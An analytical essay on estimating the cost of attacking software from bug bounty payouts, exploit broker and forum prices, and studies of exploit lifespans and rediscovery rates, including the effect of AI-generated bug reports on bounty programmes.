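Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024 partly because AI tools were beginning to change bug hunting. The tools let people with little skill submit convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, but they also find real flaws. Either effect can lead a maker to cut its rewards, but only a larger supply of real flaws suggests that attacks are getting cheaper.

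False reports are expensive to check, and Pesoli and colleagues count that expense as part of the cost of every genuine finding. Suppose an engineer who costs $150 an hour needs two hours per report. If one report in three is genuine, the software maker spends $900 on checking for each real flaw. If the share falls to one in 50, it spends $15,000 and has good reason to pay less or demand more proof, even if its software is as hard to break as before. An earlier blog post, *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?*, suggested setting rewards so that the number of reports matches what the maker's engineers can handle. Rewards set this way partly reflect how many engineers the maker employs.

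Google warned in March 2026 of a surge in AI-generated reports, including some of imaginary or trivial flaws (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). That spring it cut the basic Chrome reward for a memory-safety flaw to $500, with multipliers for more serious ones. It also asked for short reports with concrete proof, because AI had made long ones effortless to write. On Android, it shifted money towards flaws that AI tools struggle to find. The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new reports. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

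Chrome payments fell sharply as a result. The release notes for Chrome 152, from Google (2026), list $25,000 for a critical memory error in a graphics component, reported on 27 March. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists $2,500 for the same type of error, also critical and in a graphics component, reported on 8 August. A high-severity flaw from the end of July earned $500.

The two critical flaws may have differed in ways the notes don't record. But a planner who relied on single-flaw bounties would have concluded that Chrome had become ten times cheaper to attack in less than five months, while the reward for a full chain stayed at $250,000.

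The supply of real flaws did grow. The 2025 release with the two V8 payments fixed 20 flaws, whereas Chrome 152 fixed 327 and the later update another 230. Google, which had been using AI to look for flaws, found many of these itself. Its total payments to outsiders may also have grown. Google expected total rewards for 2026 to rise even as single payments fell, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. The total rises whenever the number of paid reports grows faster than the average payment shrinks, so a record annual total does not show that individual flaws have become more expensive.

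In October, Google partly reversed the cuts. It raised the basic Chrome reward to $2,000, offered $4,000 for crashes and controlled memory reads in the browser's more privileged processes, and brought back a $2,000 bonus for people who build new automated testing tools. It applied the new amounts to undecided reports made after 30 April. Two researchers who reported similar flaws on the same day in August could therefore receive very different sums, depending on how quickly Google decided each report. Comparing Chrome payments from 2026 therefore requires the date of the decision as well as the date of the report.

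Earlier the same month, on 1 October, Google had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through another programme, its bounty for open-source software, explaining that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and may still accept some reports that affect its cloud products. The programme covered the programming language Go and Protocol Buffers, a tool that many servers use to exchange data. If payouts for flaws in either have stopped since October, the closure is enough to explain it, so a planner shouldn't raise the estimated cost of attacking them on that basis.

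## Comparing platforms by price

Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for a zero-click exploit chain on an iPhone and $100,000 for an exploit against a Cisco firewall. The iPhone is probably harder to break into, but the prices don't show that it is 70 times harder, because they also depend on how badly buyers want an exploit, how many people can write one, how many people use the product and how useful it is for spying. The broker Zerodium told sellers that its payments depended on the "popularity and security level" of the software, among other things, which combines demand with difficulty.

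### What to look for besides the price

The number of exploits offered to a broker helps show whether prices rose because exploits became harder to produce or because customers wanted more of them. Suppose a broker pays $1 million for a phone exploit and receives ten good ones a year. The next year it offers $2 million. If only four arrive, exploits have probably become more expensive to produce, because the higher price should otherwise have brought in more of them. If 15 arrive, customers probably want more exploits and the higher price has attracted researchers. If the number stays at ten, both may have happened. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* attributes the recent rise in exploit prices to both demand and better security.

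Each explanation for a high price predicts something else that a planner can check:

| Explanation | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| The product is hard to break | Few finished exploits reach the market, even at high prices |
| Demand has grown | Submissions rise along with the price, often for other products too |
| Few people have the skills | The price falls when tools and tutorials spread, even if the software stays the same |
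| Many people use the product | Criminals who attack at random also pay more for it |
| The product is useful for spying | Suppliers of spyware pay far more than other buyers do |

Brokers seldom publish how many exploits they receive, but Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, described the flow of submissions in 2019 and 2020, when the company changed its iPhone prices.

### Android overtakes iOS in September 2019

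On 3 September 2019, the day Google released Android 10, Zerodium offered $2.5 million for a zero-click Android chain, compared with $2 million for the iOS equivalent. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the team that protects the EU institutions' computers, suggested that Android's security might have overtaken Apple's.

Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There are More iPhone Hacks on the Market* quotes the heads of two brokers on the reasons. Bekrar said that iOS exploits, mostly for Safari and iMessage, had flooded the market and that Zerodium had started refusing some, while Android's security was improving with every release. Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni of Crowdfense agreed that there were more iOS exploit chains, but said many weren't good enough for intelligence agencies. He also said that some "VIPs" were moving to Android. Android has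 so many versions, he said, that a chain that works on all of them is almost impossible to find, though an attacker targeting one person doesn't need one.

The evidence for an iOS surplus is fairly good. Zerodium cut its offer for a one-click iOS chain from $1.5 million to $1 million but left the zero-click offer alone. If governments had lost interest in spying on iPhones, both offers should have fallen. (CERT-EU reported a $500,000 cut to the zero-click offer, apparently confusing it with the one-click offer.)

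The evidence that Android had become harder to break is weaker, because the $2.5 million offer was for a new product. According to The Register (2019), Zerodium had previously offered up to $500,000 each for an exploit that ran code in Chrome and one that turned limited access into full control. A seller with both could have expected at most $1 million, for an attack that needed a click and might not survive a restart.

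Crowdfense didn't rank the platforms the way Zerodium did. According to SecurityWeek, Crowdfense's 2019 list offered $3 million for a zero-click chain on either system, but for chains that started in the browser it offered $2.5 million on iOS and $2 million on Android. The disagreement later grew. From April 2024 until Zerodium took down its website in January 2025, Crowdfense's top offer for iOS was $2 million above its offer for Android, while Zerodium's was $500,000 below. Both brokers were pricing exploits for the same phones, so the difference must have come from their customers, their stocks of exploits or how recently they had revised their lists.

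### The iPhone surplus of 2020

Eight months after the reversal, in May 2020, Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iOS exploit for two to three months, including Safari exploits with a sandbox escape. CyberScoop's *Zero-day broker* reports that Zerodium had already cut its offer for these Safari exploits from $500,000 to $200,000 two months earlier.

In SecurityWeek's *Increased Focus on iOS Hacking Leads to Drop in Exploit Prices*, Bekrar said iOS submissions had spiked while Android submissions stayed level. Submissions rose as the price fell, so supply had grown. The head of another broker, Zeronomicon, also reported a surplus of one kind of iOS exploit, which makes it less likely that Zerodium was simply short of money.

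Bekrar's explanation was that more people had the necessary skills. High prices had drawn researchers to iOS, and public jailbreaks, which remove Apple's restrictions from a phone, made it easier to study. Another reason, according to Zuk Avraham, the founder of two mobile security companies, was that researchers expected Apple's next chip to include memory tagging, a protection that would make some exploits worth less, and were selling what they had before it came out.

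These explanations imply different attack costs. If research had become easier, exploits had become cheaper to make and would stay cheap until Apple improved its defences. If sellers were clearing their stock, the price should have recovered once the stock was gone, and the cost of making a new exploit might not have changed. Crowdfense offered $2.5 million for a Safari chain on iOS in 2019 and between $2.5 million and $3.5 million in 2024, which suggests that any collapse in price was temporary, though Crowdfense is a different buyer.

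Bekrar told CyberScoop that a spike in supply means a product's security is getting worse. That may have been true of Safari, but Zerodium did not change its prices for zero-click and persistent attacks, which Bekrar called "unicorns" because only a few became available each year. A company worried about zero-click attacks on its executives' phones therefore had no reason to lower its estimate of attacker cost.

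### Apple's memory protections of 2025

Apple introduced memory tagging in September 2025, five years after the sellers had expected it. The system gives each block of memory a secret tag, and the chip stops any program that tries to use the block without that tag. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains that the company built the full set of protections into the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air mainly to make spyware more expensive. Apple's attack team tried to adapt exploit chains that had worked on earlier iPhones and couldn't get any of them working again, even by swapping in new flaws.

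Apple has an interest in that result, but a researcher who had sold exploits to the US government agreed with the general point. The researcher told TechCrunch that the protections would make exploits slower and more expensive to develop, and therefore raise their price (*Apple's latest iPhone security feature just made life more difficult*).

Prices on the main public list have not risen. According to TrendAI, Crowdfense's top offer for iOS was $7 million in April 2026, seven months after Apple's announcement, the same as in April 2024.

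The protections may still have worked. Crowdfense may not have revised its 2024 list, and a chain that works only on older iPhones may still qualify for a large payment. A buyer's offer also depends on what its customers will pay. Suppose those customers value an iPhone chain at $8 million, and the protections raise its production cost from $4 million to $9 million. Crowdfense has no reason to raise its $7 million offer to $9 million, because its customers wouldn't pay that much, so the offer stays on the website and nobody fills it. A successful protection can therefore reduce sales without changing the advertised price.

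Falling development costs could also hide the protections' effect on price. Schneier on Security (2026) describes a small team that used an AI model, Mythos Preview, to build a working exploit for the core of macOS on Apple's M5 chip in under a week, despite the protections. An attack on an iPhone would need more than this one component. But if AI makes exploits cheaper to develop while the protections make them more expensive, the price might barely move.

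A better test would compare one broker's offers on the same day for the iPhone 16 and the iPhone 17. Both phones run the same operating system and have similar owners, so most of the price difference would come from the new hardware. Crowdfense's published prices don't distinguish between models.

### Why phones dominate the lists

SecurityWeek reported that in January 2019 Zerodium doubled its top offer for a Windows exploit to $1 million. It also doubled its offers for Chrome and for the Apache and Microsoft IIS web servers, to $500,000. Software from three makers is unlikely to have become twice as hard to attack at once. Competition is a much better explanation for a general rise, since Crowdfense had entered the market the year before.

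Phones were still far ahead. After the September 2019 changes, Enterprise Times (2019) counted six types of mobile attack worth $1 million or more on Zerodium's list, and only one for desktops and servers. Crowdfense's lists show how the gap has developed since then:

| Target | Highest offer, 2019 | Offer on the list in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| iOS, zero-click | $3 million | $5 million to $7 million |
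| Android, zero-click | $3 million | $5 million |
| iOS through Safari | $2.5 million | $2.5 million to $3.5 million |
| Android through Chrome | $2 million | $2 million to $3 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

The offer for desktop Chrome hasn't changed, while the top offer for Chrome on Android has risen by half. The two browsers share much of their code, so better browser security can't easily explain the difference. Android's own defences may have improved faster than those of desktop systems, or Crowdfense's customers may want phone exploits more than they used to. The biggest increases were for zero-click attacks, the kind most useful for secretly watching one person.

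SecurityWeek notes that customers use these exploits to spy on specific targets or build them into spyware. A phone suits that purpose because it holds its owner's messages and goes wherever the owner goes. Comparing Crowdfense's prices with TrendAI's figures from the Pwn2Own hacking contests gives a rough estimate of how much a phone's usefulness for spying adds to the price. At Pwn2Own, a full chain against a phone earned up to $250,000 and an attack on a small office router up to $25,000, a ratio of ten to one. Crowdfense offers at least $5 million for the phone chain and $50,000 for the router attack, or 100 to one.

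The contest's organisers report the flaws to the makers and have no use for spyware, so demand from surveillance customers probably explains a lot of the much larger gap at Crowdfense. The contest may also have accepted simpler phone attacks than the zero-click chains Crowdfense wants, which would explain some of the gap.

Prices for exploits of corporate firewalls and remote-access gateways are harder to interpret. TrendAI considers these exploits badly underpriced for the access they give. They are certainly in demand, since attackers ran four major campaigns in 18 months against one gateway, Ivanti Connect Secure, which has about 33,000 installations. If buyers want these exploits and still pay only $100,000, the exploits are presumably easy to produce. But many of the attackers are state groups that may find their own flaws and never deal with Crowdfense, and Crowdfense's customers may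 have little interest in firewalls.

The planner needs to know whether anyone accepts Crowdfense's $100,000 for a firewall exploit. If researchers regularly do, the exploits probably cost them less than that to make. If nobody does, the price shows only how little Crowdfense's customers will pay, and an exploit could cost $50,000 or $500,000 to make.

Developer tools often have no published price. Zerodium's programme page named dozens of products, from iOS to the discussion-board software phpBB, but no code editor, source-code host or build system, though it invited sellers to ask about unlisted products. A customer who wants to track a dissident has little use for an attack on a build system, but someone trying to steal a company's source code might pay a great deal for one. A planner should therefore record a missing price as unknown rather than low.

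### What criminals pay for

Criminals who infect computers in bulk rank products very differently from exploit brokers. *Economic factors of vulnerability trade and exploitation*, Luca Allodi's study of a Russian cybercrime forum, found 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities, sold or rented in 38 packages between July 2010 and April 2017. All the exploits attacked software from Microsoft, Adobe or Oracle. None was for a phone, although by 2015 brokers were offering more for iPhone exploits than for any others.

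These exploits were cheap n-days. A package sold outright cost about $3,000 on average and $8,000 at most. Exploits averaged $3,200 for Microsoft Office, $2,400 for Windows and less than $600 for Adobe Flash.

The order of these prices depended on how long each flaw had been public. In Allodi's model, doubling the age of an exploit for Oracle's Java cut its price by 61 percent, while doubling the age of a Microsoft exploit cut it by only about 5 percent. The model's coefficients imply that a Java exploit was worth more than a Microsoft one for roughly the first two weeks and less after that. This estimate is rough because the data included only five Java exploits sold outright. Still, comparing a new exploit for one product with an old exploit for another could easily reverse the ranking.

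Java is also an example of how hardening affects a market. Around 2013, browsers began blocking Java by default and Oracle tightened Java's security settings. The number of new Java exploits on the forum then fell sharply.

Allodi's rule of thumb in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) is that when the price of an exploit doubles, the odds that criminals use it in mass attacks halve. Of 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year, 66 had turned up in mass attacks, or odds of 5.5 to one. Halving those odds lowers the probability of mass use from 85 to 73 percent. The rule describes a correlation and leaves out zero-days and targeted attacks. For an ordinary company, though, a cheap exploit may be more dangerous than an expensive one because more criminals will use it.

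Supply on the forums follows what criminals ask for. In *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*, Fuentes and Ding studied posts from January 2019 to December 2020, when Android reached the top of Zerodium's list. Microsoft products made up 47 percent of the exploits that users requested and 51 percent of those on sale. Android made up 5 percent of requests and 6 percent of exploits on sale.

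### Forum asking prices

Zero-days cost more on the forums, but their prices are less reliable. *Dark Deals* (Pavlovskaia and Belousov, 2024), a study for the security company Kaspersky, examined 414 forum and Telegram advertisements, some of them duplicates. Pavlovskaia's slides for the study extended the count to about 550 exploits over 21 months. The average asking price was about $100,000 for an exploit that ran code remotely and $60,000 for one that turned limited access into full control.

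Prices vary enormously around the averages. One seller asked $1.8 million for an Outlook exploit in May 2024, when prices for earlier ones had ranged from $100 to $300,000. An asking price is also no proof that anyone will pay it. The ransomware group Mallox advertised an Office exploit at $100,000, cut the price to $75,000 and still had no buyer after a month.

Asking prices from spring 2026 look odd beside Crowdfense's offers. The first three come from Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) and the last from its *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026).

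| Target | Forum asking price | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|---|
| WordPress, no login needed | $105,000 | $500,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Microsoft Outlook, zero-click | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| iOS, full access | $17,000 | $5 million to $7 million |

All four sellers could apparently have earned more from Crowdfense. Some may have been unable to deal with a broker because of who they were, or may have planned to sell several copies. Others probably didn't have what they advertised. The Exchange listing cites flaws that Microsoft patched in 2021. The iOS seller claimed the exploit worked on the iPhone 17's chip, which has Apple's new protections, and offered non-exclusive copies from $900.

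A planner should ignore a forum price unless there is evidence that somebody tested the exploit and bought it. If the listed prices were accurate measures of attacker cost, WordPress would be six times as expensive to attack as an iPhone.

### Comparisons that hold up

A comparison of two platforms should use prices from the same buyer. When Operation Zero announced its $20 million offer for phone exploits in 2023, Zerodium was offering $2.5 million for Android and $2 million for iOS. A planner who took the iOS price from Operation Zero and the Android price from Zerodium would have made iOS look eight times as hard to break as Android. Taking the Android price from Operation Zero and the iOS price from Zerodium would have made Android look ten times as hard to break as iOS.

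The prices should also come from lists that the buyers last revised at the same time, regardless of when anyone viewed them. Operation Zero's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, claimed that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public lists showed. Old lists are a real problem, although he also had a reason to make his own offer look less extravagant.

The terms have to match too, including the number of clicks, persistence, exclusivity, the versions covered and whether the maker knows about the flaw. Fuentes and Ding report that the price of an exploit for a Zyxel storage device fell from $20,000 to $2,000 in six months. The $20,000 was a seller's asking price for a zero-day and the $2,000 was the most a buyer would pay after the patch, so some of the fall comes from comparing a seller's price with a buyer's.

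Demand can still distort a comparison that meets all these conditions. Crowdfense lists $1.5 million for a full chain against desktop Chrome and $300,000 for one against Firefox. Chrome also has many times as many users, which can raise demand, so it isn't necessarily five times as hard to break. If researchers kept selling Firefox chains at $300,000 while nobody filled the Chrome offer for several years, a planner could use $300,000 as a ceiling on the cost of attacking Firefox. The floor for Chrome would be $1.5 million minus whatever extra researchers want for dealing with a broker, provided that capable teams had tried and had no better buyer. Unlike the price ratio alone, these two bounds would support the claim that Chrome costs more to attack.

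## Adjusting for how long exploits last and how often others find them

Two exploits with the same price can cost an attacker very different amounts over time. An attacker who needs continuous access has to replace an exploit that lasts six months about fourteen times as often as one that lasts seven years. The best-known estimate, an average life of 6.9 years, comes from exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016, so a planner should adjust it before applying it to software in 2026.

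### How RAND arrived at 6.9 years

Ablon and Bogart had records of 207 exploits up to March 2016. By then other people had disclosed the flaws behind 75 of them, and the group had disclosed another 8 itself. Another 66 were still secret. Software makers had removed the flaws behind 21 by rewriting code, apparently without noticing them, and 13 were in products that nobody maintained any more. The status of the last 24 was uncertain.

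To estimate lifespan, Ablon and Bogart kept 127 exploits that had a recorded discovery date and were either still secret (64) or disclosed by others (63).

Averaging the lifetimes of only those exploits that are no longer secret gives too low a figure, because it leaves out the longest-lived ones. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients outlive a study, also includes the exploits that are still secret. An exploit from early 2013 that was still secret in early 2016 had lasted at least three years, so it counts as a survivor in each of those years and then drops out of the calculation.

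In the first year after discovery, 26 of the 127 exploits died and 5 dropped out because the study ended before they were a year old. Counting each of those 5 as half an exploit leaves 124.5 at risk, of which 79 percent survived. The second year began with 96 exploits, of which 10 died and 7 dropped out, so 89 percent survived by the same method. Multiplying the two unrounded survival rates gives a chance of about 71 percent of lasting two years. Repeating this for later years gives a survival curve, on which a quarter of exploits had died by 1.51 years, half by 5.07 and three quarters by 9.53.

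The mean is harder to get, because it depends on the end of the curve, where too few exploits remained. Ablon and Bogart filled the gap by assuming a constant death rate. The mean life L is then the total time observed divided by the number of deaths. Their yearly figures imply about 434 exploit-years of observation and 63 deaths, which gives 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84. The share still alive after t years is

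S(t) = e^(−t/L)

| Share of exploits dead | Time on the survival curve | Time with a constant death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1.51 years | 1.99 years |
| 50 percent | 5.07 years | 4.78 years |
| 75 percent | 9.53 years | 9.57 years |

The close match in the last row is weak evidence, because only three exploits were still under observation after nine years and the death of one of them determined the 9.53. The early years have far more data, and the constant rate fits them worse. It predicts about 17 deaths in the first year, but there were 26. The death rate was about 23 per 100 exploit-years in the first year and between 11 and 12 after that. Ablon and Bogart considered this variation small compared with the uncertainty, but it is what one would expect if some flaws are easy to find and others are hard to find. In that case, an exploit that has already survived a year is a safer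 purchase than a new one.

The 6.9-year mean also leaves out exploit deaths that matter to an attacker. An attacker targeting an up-to-date computer loses access when the software's maker rewrites the vulnerable code, whether or not anyone noticed the flaw. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits died this way. If the 21 exploits lost to rewrites had counted as deaths, and each had lasted 3.4 years (the average time an exploit was observed), the mean would be about 6.0 years.

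The nine exploits that the group bought from outsiders had much shorter lives. Software makers removed two by rewriting code, and other people disclosed the remaining seven after an average of 1.4 years. With only seven disclosures, the true average could easily be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.6 years. Even so, an attacker who buys exploits is in the same position as the group was when it bought these, so 1.4 years is probably a better starting point for that attacker than 6.9.

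The sample is too small to support a separate figure for each product. The estimated mean lifetime was 8.6 years for Linux exploits and 6.4 for Windows exploits, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only three of the 207 exploits worked on Android.

### Three collision rates from one stockpile

Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share of a stockpile that its owner would lose to collisions. It was 5.76 percent if the owner threw out dead exploits once a year, 0.87 percent if the owner did so every 90 days, and 40 percent if the owner threw nothing out over the whole 14 years.

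A mean life of 6.9 years implies that the yearly risk of losing an exploit is 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5 percent. That is more than twice the 5.76 percent that people often quote for this risk.

Part of the difference arises because the yearly figure divides deaths by the whole stockpile, including exploits for unmaintained products, exploits that makers had removed by rewriting code, and exploits of uncertain status. These made up roughly 40 percent of the stockpile in a typical year, and none of them could count as a collision. If 13.5 percent of the other 60 percent die, the loss is 8 percent of the total.

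The 5.76 percent is also a median, which gives little weight to bad years. Suppose an owner loses 2, 4, 6, 15 and 28 percent in five successive years. The median loss is 6 percent, but the average is 11 percent, and the average determines how many replacements the owner has to buy. Medians also don't add up over time. The median loss over 90 days was 0.87 percent, which would come to only 3.5 percent a year if it were steady. With 30-day intervals the median was zero, because no exploit died in most months.

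The 40 percent includes the 8 exploits that the group disclosed itself. Without them, the figure is 36 percent. It also combines exploits found in 2002 with ones found in 2015, so it is not the chance that an exploit dies within 14 years. That chance would be 87 percent if exploits died at a constant rate and lasted 6.9 years on average.

The 13.5 percent figure is better for estimating the cost of replacing exploits over a long period, and the 21 percent that died in their first year is better for a newly found exploit.

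### Why other studies disagree

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, measured collisions from the defenders' side. They took 2,679 serious flaws in four products and counted how many a second, independent party had also reported. The share was 12.7 percent overall:

| Product | Period | Flaws | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8 percent |
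| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0 percent |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9 percent |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5 percent |

Estimates of how often others find the same flaw depend heavily on the counting rules. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported the original result as 15 to 20 percent within a year. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, then announced two mistakes. Many of the Chrome duplicates were repeat reports of the same flaw by Google's automatic testing system or by one person. The rate for Chrome was 6.2 percent in interim slides and 10.8 percent in the final version, after a check by hand.

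Poor records can hide collisions too. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only one group, so Heartbleed isn't among the two duplicates in the table.

Earlier studies found lower rates. In 2005 Andy Ozment counted how often Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited more than one finder. Herr and colleagues give Ozment's result as just under 8 percent in one place and 6.84 percent in another. They also cite a 2013 study by Matthew Finifter and colleagues that found 4.6 percent for Chrome.

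A duplicate rate doesn't convert into an exploit lifespan. Herr and colleagues' count runs from a flaw's first report until, in effect, the maker publishes a fix, because after that nobody has a reason to report it again. In Chrome, 6.9 percent of flaws had a second report within a month, but only 10.2 percent had one within a year. Projecting the first month's rate over twelve months would give 58 percent. A spy's exploit, by contrast, uses a flaw that nobody has reported yet, and the spy wants to know when somebody will.

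Bounty hunters look at the same popular products, often with the same tools, and quickly report what they find. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different methods to find them. The bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9 percent of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1 percent in the next tier. If severe flaws are usually harder to find, a stock of carefully chosen exploits should have fewer collisions than an ordinary bounty programme.

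Practitioners often talk about a shelf life of around a year, but this may be a minimum rather than an average, so it need not conflict with a mean life of 6.9 years. One development team told Ablon and Bogart that customers were happy if an exploit stayed secret and usable for at least 12 months, though the team called this more of an emotional benchmark than one based on operational data. The team itself preferred its exploits to die after 18 months, so that it could sell new ones. More than four in five exploits would last at least 12 months if the mean life were 6.9 years, and about half would if it were 1.4 years.

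There is even less evidence about secret government stockpiles. Herr and colleagues note that one of five serious flaws in a leak of National Security Agency tools had already appeared in attacks by others. They warn against treating this as a 20 percent collision rate, because nobody outside the agency knows how the five compare with the rest of its stock.

### What overlap says about the flaws that remain

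Collisions also give a rough idea of how many flaws are left, through a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws in a browser and a second team, working separately, finds 50, of which 6 are the same. The first team found 12 percent of the second team's flaws. If it also found 12 percent of all the flaws in the browser, there are 500. In general,

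N = n₁n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found, m is the number they have in common and N is the estimated total. The two teams found 104 different flaws between them, so about 396 remain. If they had 30 in common instead, the total would be 100 and only 20 would remain.

If fixing every reported flaw would remove about a fifth of the total, an attacker who loses an exploit has many replacements to choose from. If it would remove four fifths, the attacker has few.

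The estimate is rough even when the method's assumptions hold. An overlap of 6 could easily have been 3 or 12 by chance, and plausible totals range from about 230 to 1,400. A bigger problem is that the method assumes all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose a browser has 40 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones, and each team finds half the easy ones and 2 percent of the hard ones. Each team then has 40 flaws, and on average they share about 10.4. The formula gives a total of about 154, when there are 1,040.

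Herr and colleagues' data suggest that flaws differ at least this much. If all Chrome flaws were equally easy to find and stayed open to reports for the same time, about 7 percent of those with one duplicate should have had a second by chance, but about 20 percent did. Some of these flaws may have stayed unfixed for longer, but Herr and colleagues also suggest that the rediscovered flaws are shallower. A high duplicate rate in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence that the product is running out of flaws.

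A low rate is also ambiguous, as Ablon and Bogart point out, because RAND's would fit either a very large number of flaws or a smaller number that are very hard to find. They also describe 24 "close collisions", in which somebody published a flaw in nearly the same piece of code as one of the group's exploits. Nine of the exploits survived, even though the software's maker had just been working on the code around them.

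### From a price to a yearly cost

An attacker who wants access for many years has to keep replacing exploits as they die. The long-run yearly cost is

P/L + u

where P is the price of an exploit, L is its mean life in years and u is the yearly upkeep. Peter Williams, who sold stolen exploits to Operation Zero, agreed in one contract to provide support at $10,000 a month, so the table below uses $120,000 for u. The price is $1 million.

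| Mean life | P/L | Long-run yearly cost, with upkeep | Cost of a single year, with upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | $145,000 | $265,000 | $1.26 million |
| 1.4 years | $714,000 | $834,000 | $1.83 million |
| 0.5 years | $2 million | $2.12 million | $3.12 million |

The last column gives the cost for an attacker who needs access for only one year. This attacker has to buy an exploit at the start and can expect to buy 1/L replacements during the year, so the cost is P(1 + 1/L) + u. Even if the first exploit would have lasted seven years, the attacker has to pay its full price for one year of use, unless they can lease it or resell it. Using $265,000 for this attacker would understate the cost by a factor of nearly five.

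The mean lifetime is the right measure here, even though the median better describes a typical exploit. Someone who buys many exploits saves a lot of money when one happens to last 15 years, and the median doesn't reflect that saving.

When exploits stop working sooner, their price can fall while the yearly cost of access rises, so price alone can make attacks seem to be getting cheaper when they are not. Suppose a buyer used to pay $1 million for an exploit that lasted 1.4 years on average. If the average falls to six months, the buyer may refuse to pay more than $500,000. At that price, the yearly cost before upkeep rises from about $714,000 to $1 million.

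### From a price to a cost per use

In Schechter and Smith's model, an exploit with a chance d of exposure at each use lasts for 1/d uses on average. The cost per use is therefore

P ÷ (1/d) = P × d

If an exploit costs $1 million and each use has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, the expected cost per use is $20,000. If better monitoring raises that chance to 20 percent, the expected cost rises to $200,000, even though the exploit's price hasn't changed. That gives attackers a reason to save their best exploits for targets that are worth the risk.

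The formula assumes that exposure is the only way to lose an exploit. If the owner uses it n times a year and it would otherwise last L years on average, the cost per use is

P × (d + 1/(nL))

If an exploit costs $1 million, lasts 1.4 years on average and has a 2 percent chance of exposure per use, an owner who uses it 100 times a year pays about $27,000 per use, mostly because of the risk of exposure. An owner who uses it once a year pays about $734,000 per use, nearly all of it because the exploit will probably stop working before it is used much. For an attacker who wants the exploit only for a single theft, the cost is the full $1 million.

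Good values for d are hard to find. None of the exploit developers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart believed that a customer's use had killed one of their exploits, which would suggest that d is small, but they also didn't know when or how customers had used the exploits. A planner also risks counting the same deaths twice, because any exploits in the RAND data that died through use have already shortened the 6.9 years.

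### What the US Marine Corps would pay for five working weapons

In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, also a RAND study, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated that keeping at least five weapons working at once for five years would cost roughly $125 million to $375 million. Five weapons for five years makes 25 weapon-years, so the cost is $5 million to $15 million per weapon-year, far above the figures in the table for a $1 million exploit.

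Much of the difference comes from what the study includes. In the simulation, the Marine Corps develops 20 tools a year. Three quarters are exploits, and the rest are implants, which keep an attacker's access open, and payloads, which do the intended damage or spying. Tierney and colleagues took exploit costs from Zerodium's price list, using $632,500, $1,255,000 or $1,877,500 depending on complexity. They assumed an implant costs four times as much as an exploit, so implants make up 15 percent of the tools but about 40 percent of the development cost.

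Five is also the minimum number of working tools, not the average. The tools arrive in yearly batches and then stop working one by one, so a programme that never drops below five will have more most of the time. With the lifespans in the study, which average about 230 days across all the products, 20 new tools a year would keep about 12 working on average, at a cost of roughly $2 million to $6 million a year per working tool.

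The lifespans come from 233 flaws, most of which attackers had used before a fix existed:

| Product | Flaws | Median life | Mean life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop programs and browsers | 98 | 63 days | 126 days |
| Desktop operating systems | 60 | 82 days | 165 days |
| Phones | 20 | 91 days | 132 days |
| Firewalls and other security products | 9 | 179 days | 516 days |
| Company networks and email servers | 10 | 510 days | 1,115 days |
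| Home routers and similar devices | 8 | 1,169 days | 1,078 days |

The estimates of four months for a browser flaw and 6.9 years are not directly comparable, because the two studies measured different things. Tierney and colleagues seldom knew when a flaw first appeared, so they counted from the last major release before its discovery until the fix, though flaws are often older than that release. Their sources also list mainly flaws that attackers were caught using, whereas half the exploits in the earlier study were still secret when it ended. Both choices make lives look shorter. However, an attacker seldom finds a flaw on the day of a release, so attackers have less time to use it than the table suggests.

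The evidence that flaws last longer in company networks and home routers is stronger, because the differences from most of the other products are statistically significant despite the small samples. These flaws stay usable even longer than the table shows, since it counts only the time until a fix is released and many owners take months to install it. An exploit for a company's email server may therefore cost less per year of use than a browser exploit with the same price.

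The estimate depends heavily on how long a tool lasts. When Tierney and colleagues assumed that a tool lasts only until the next minor update (every 20 days on average for phones), the simulated Marine Corps had to develop 200 tools instead of 100. In the most complex case, the cost rose to about $625 million, or $25 million per weapon-year.

### Half-days and searches by AI

All these lifespans and collision rates date from when people did most of the searching, with help from simple automatic tools. In August 2026, d'Antoine, who writes for the security firm Margin Research, argued in *Introducing the Half-Day* that AI has changed what a zero-day is worth. D'Antoine uses "half-day" for an exploit of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, in software that AI models search heavily. The exploit's owner has to assume that somebody else will find the flaw soon.

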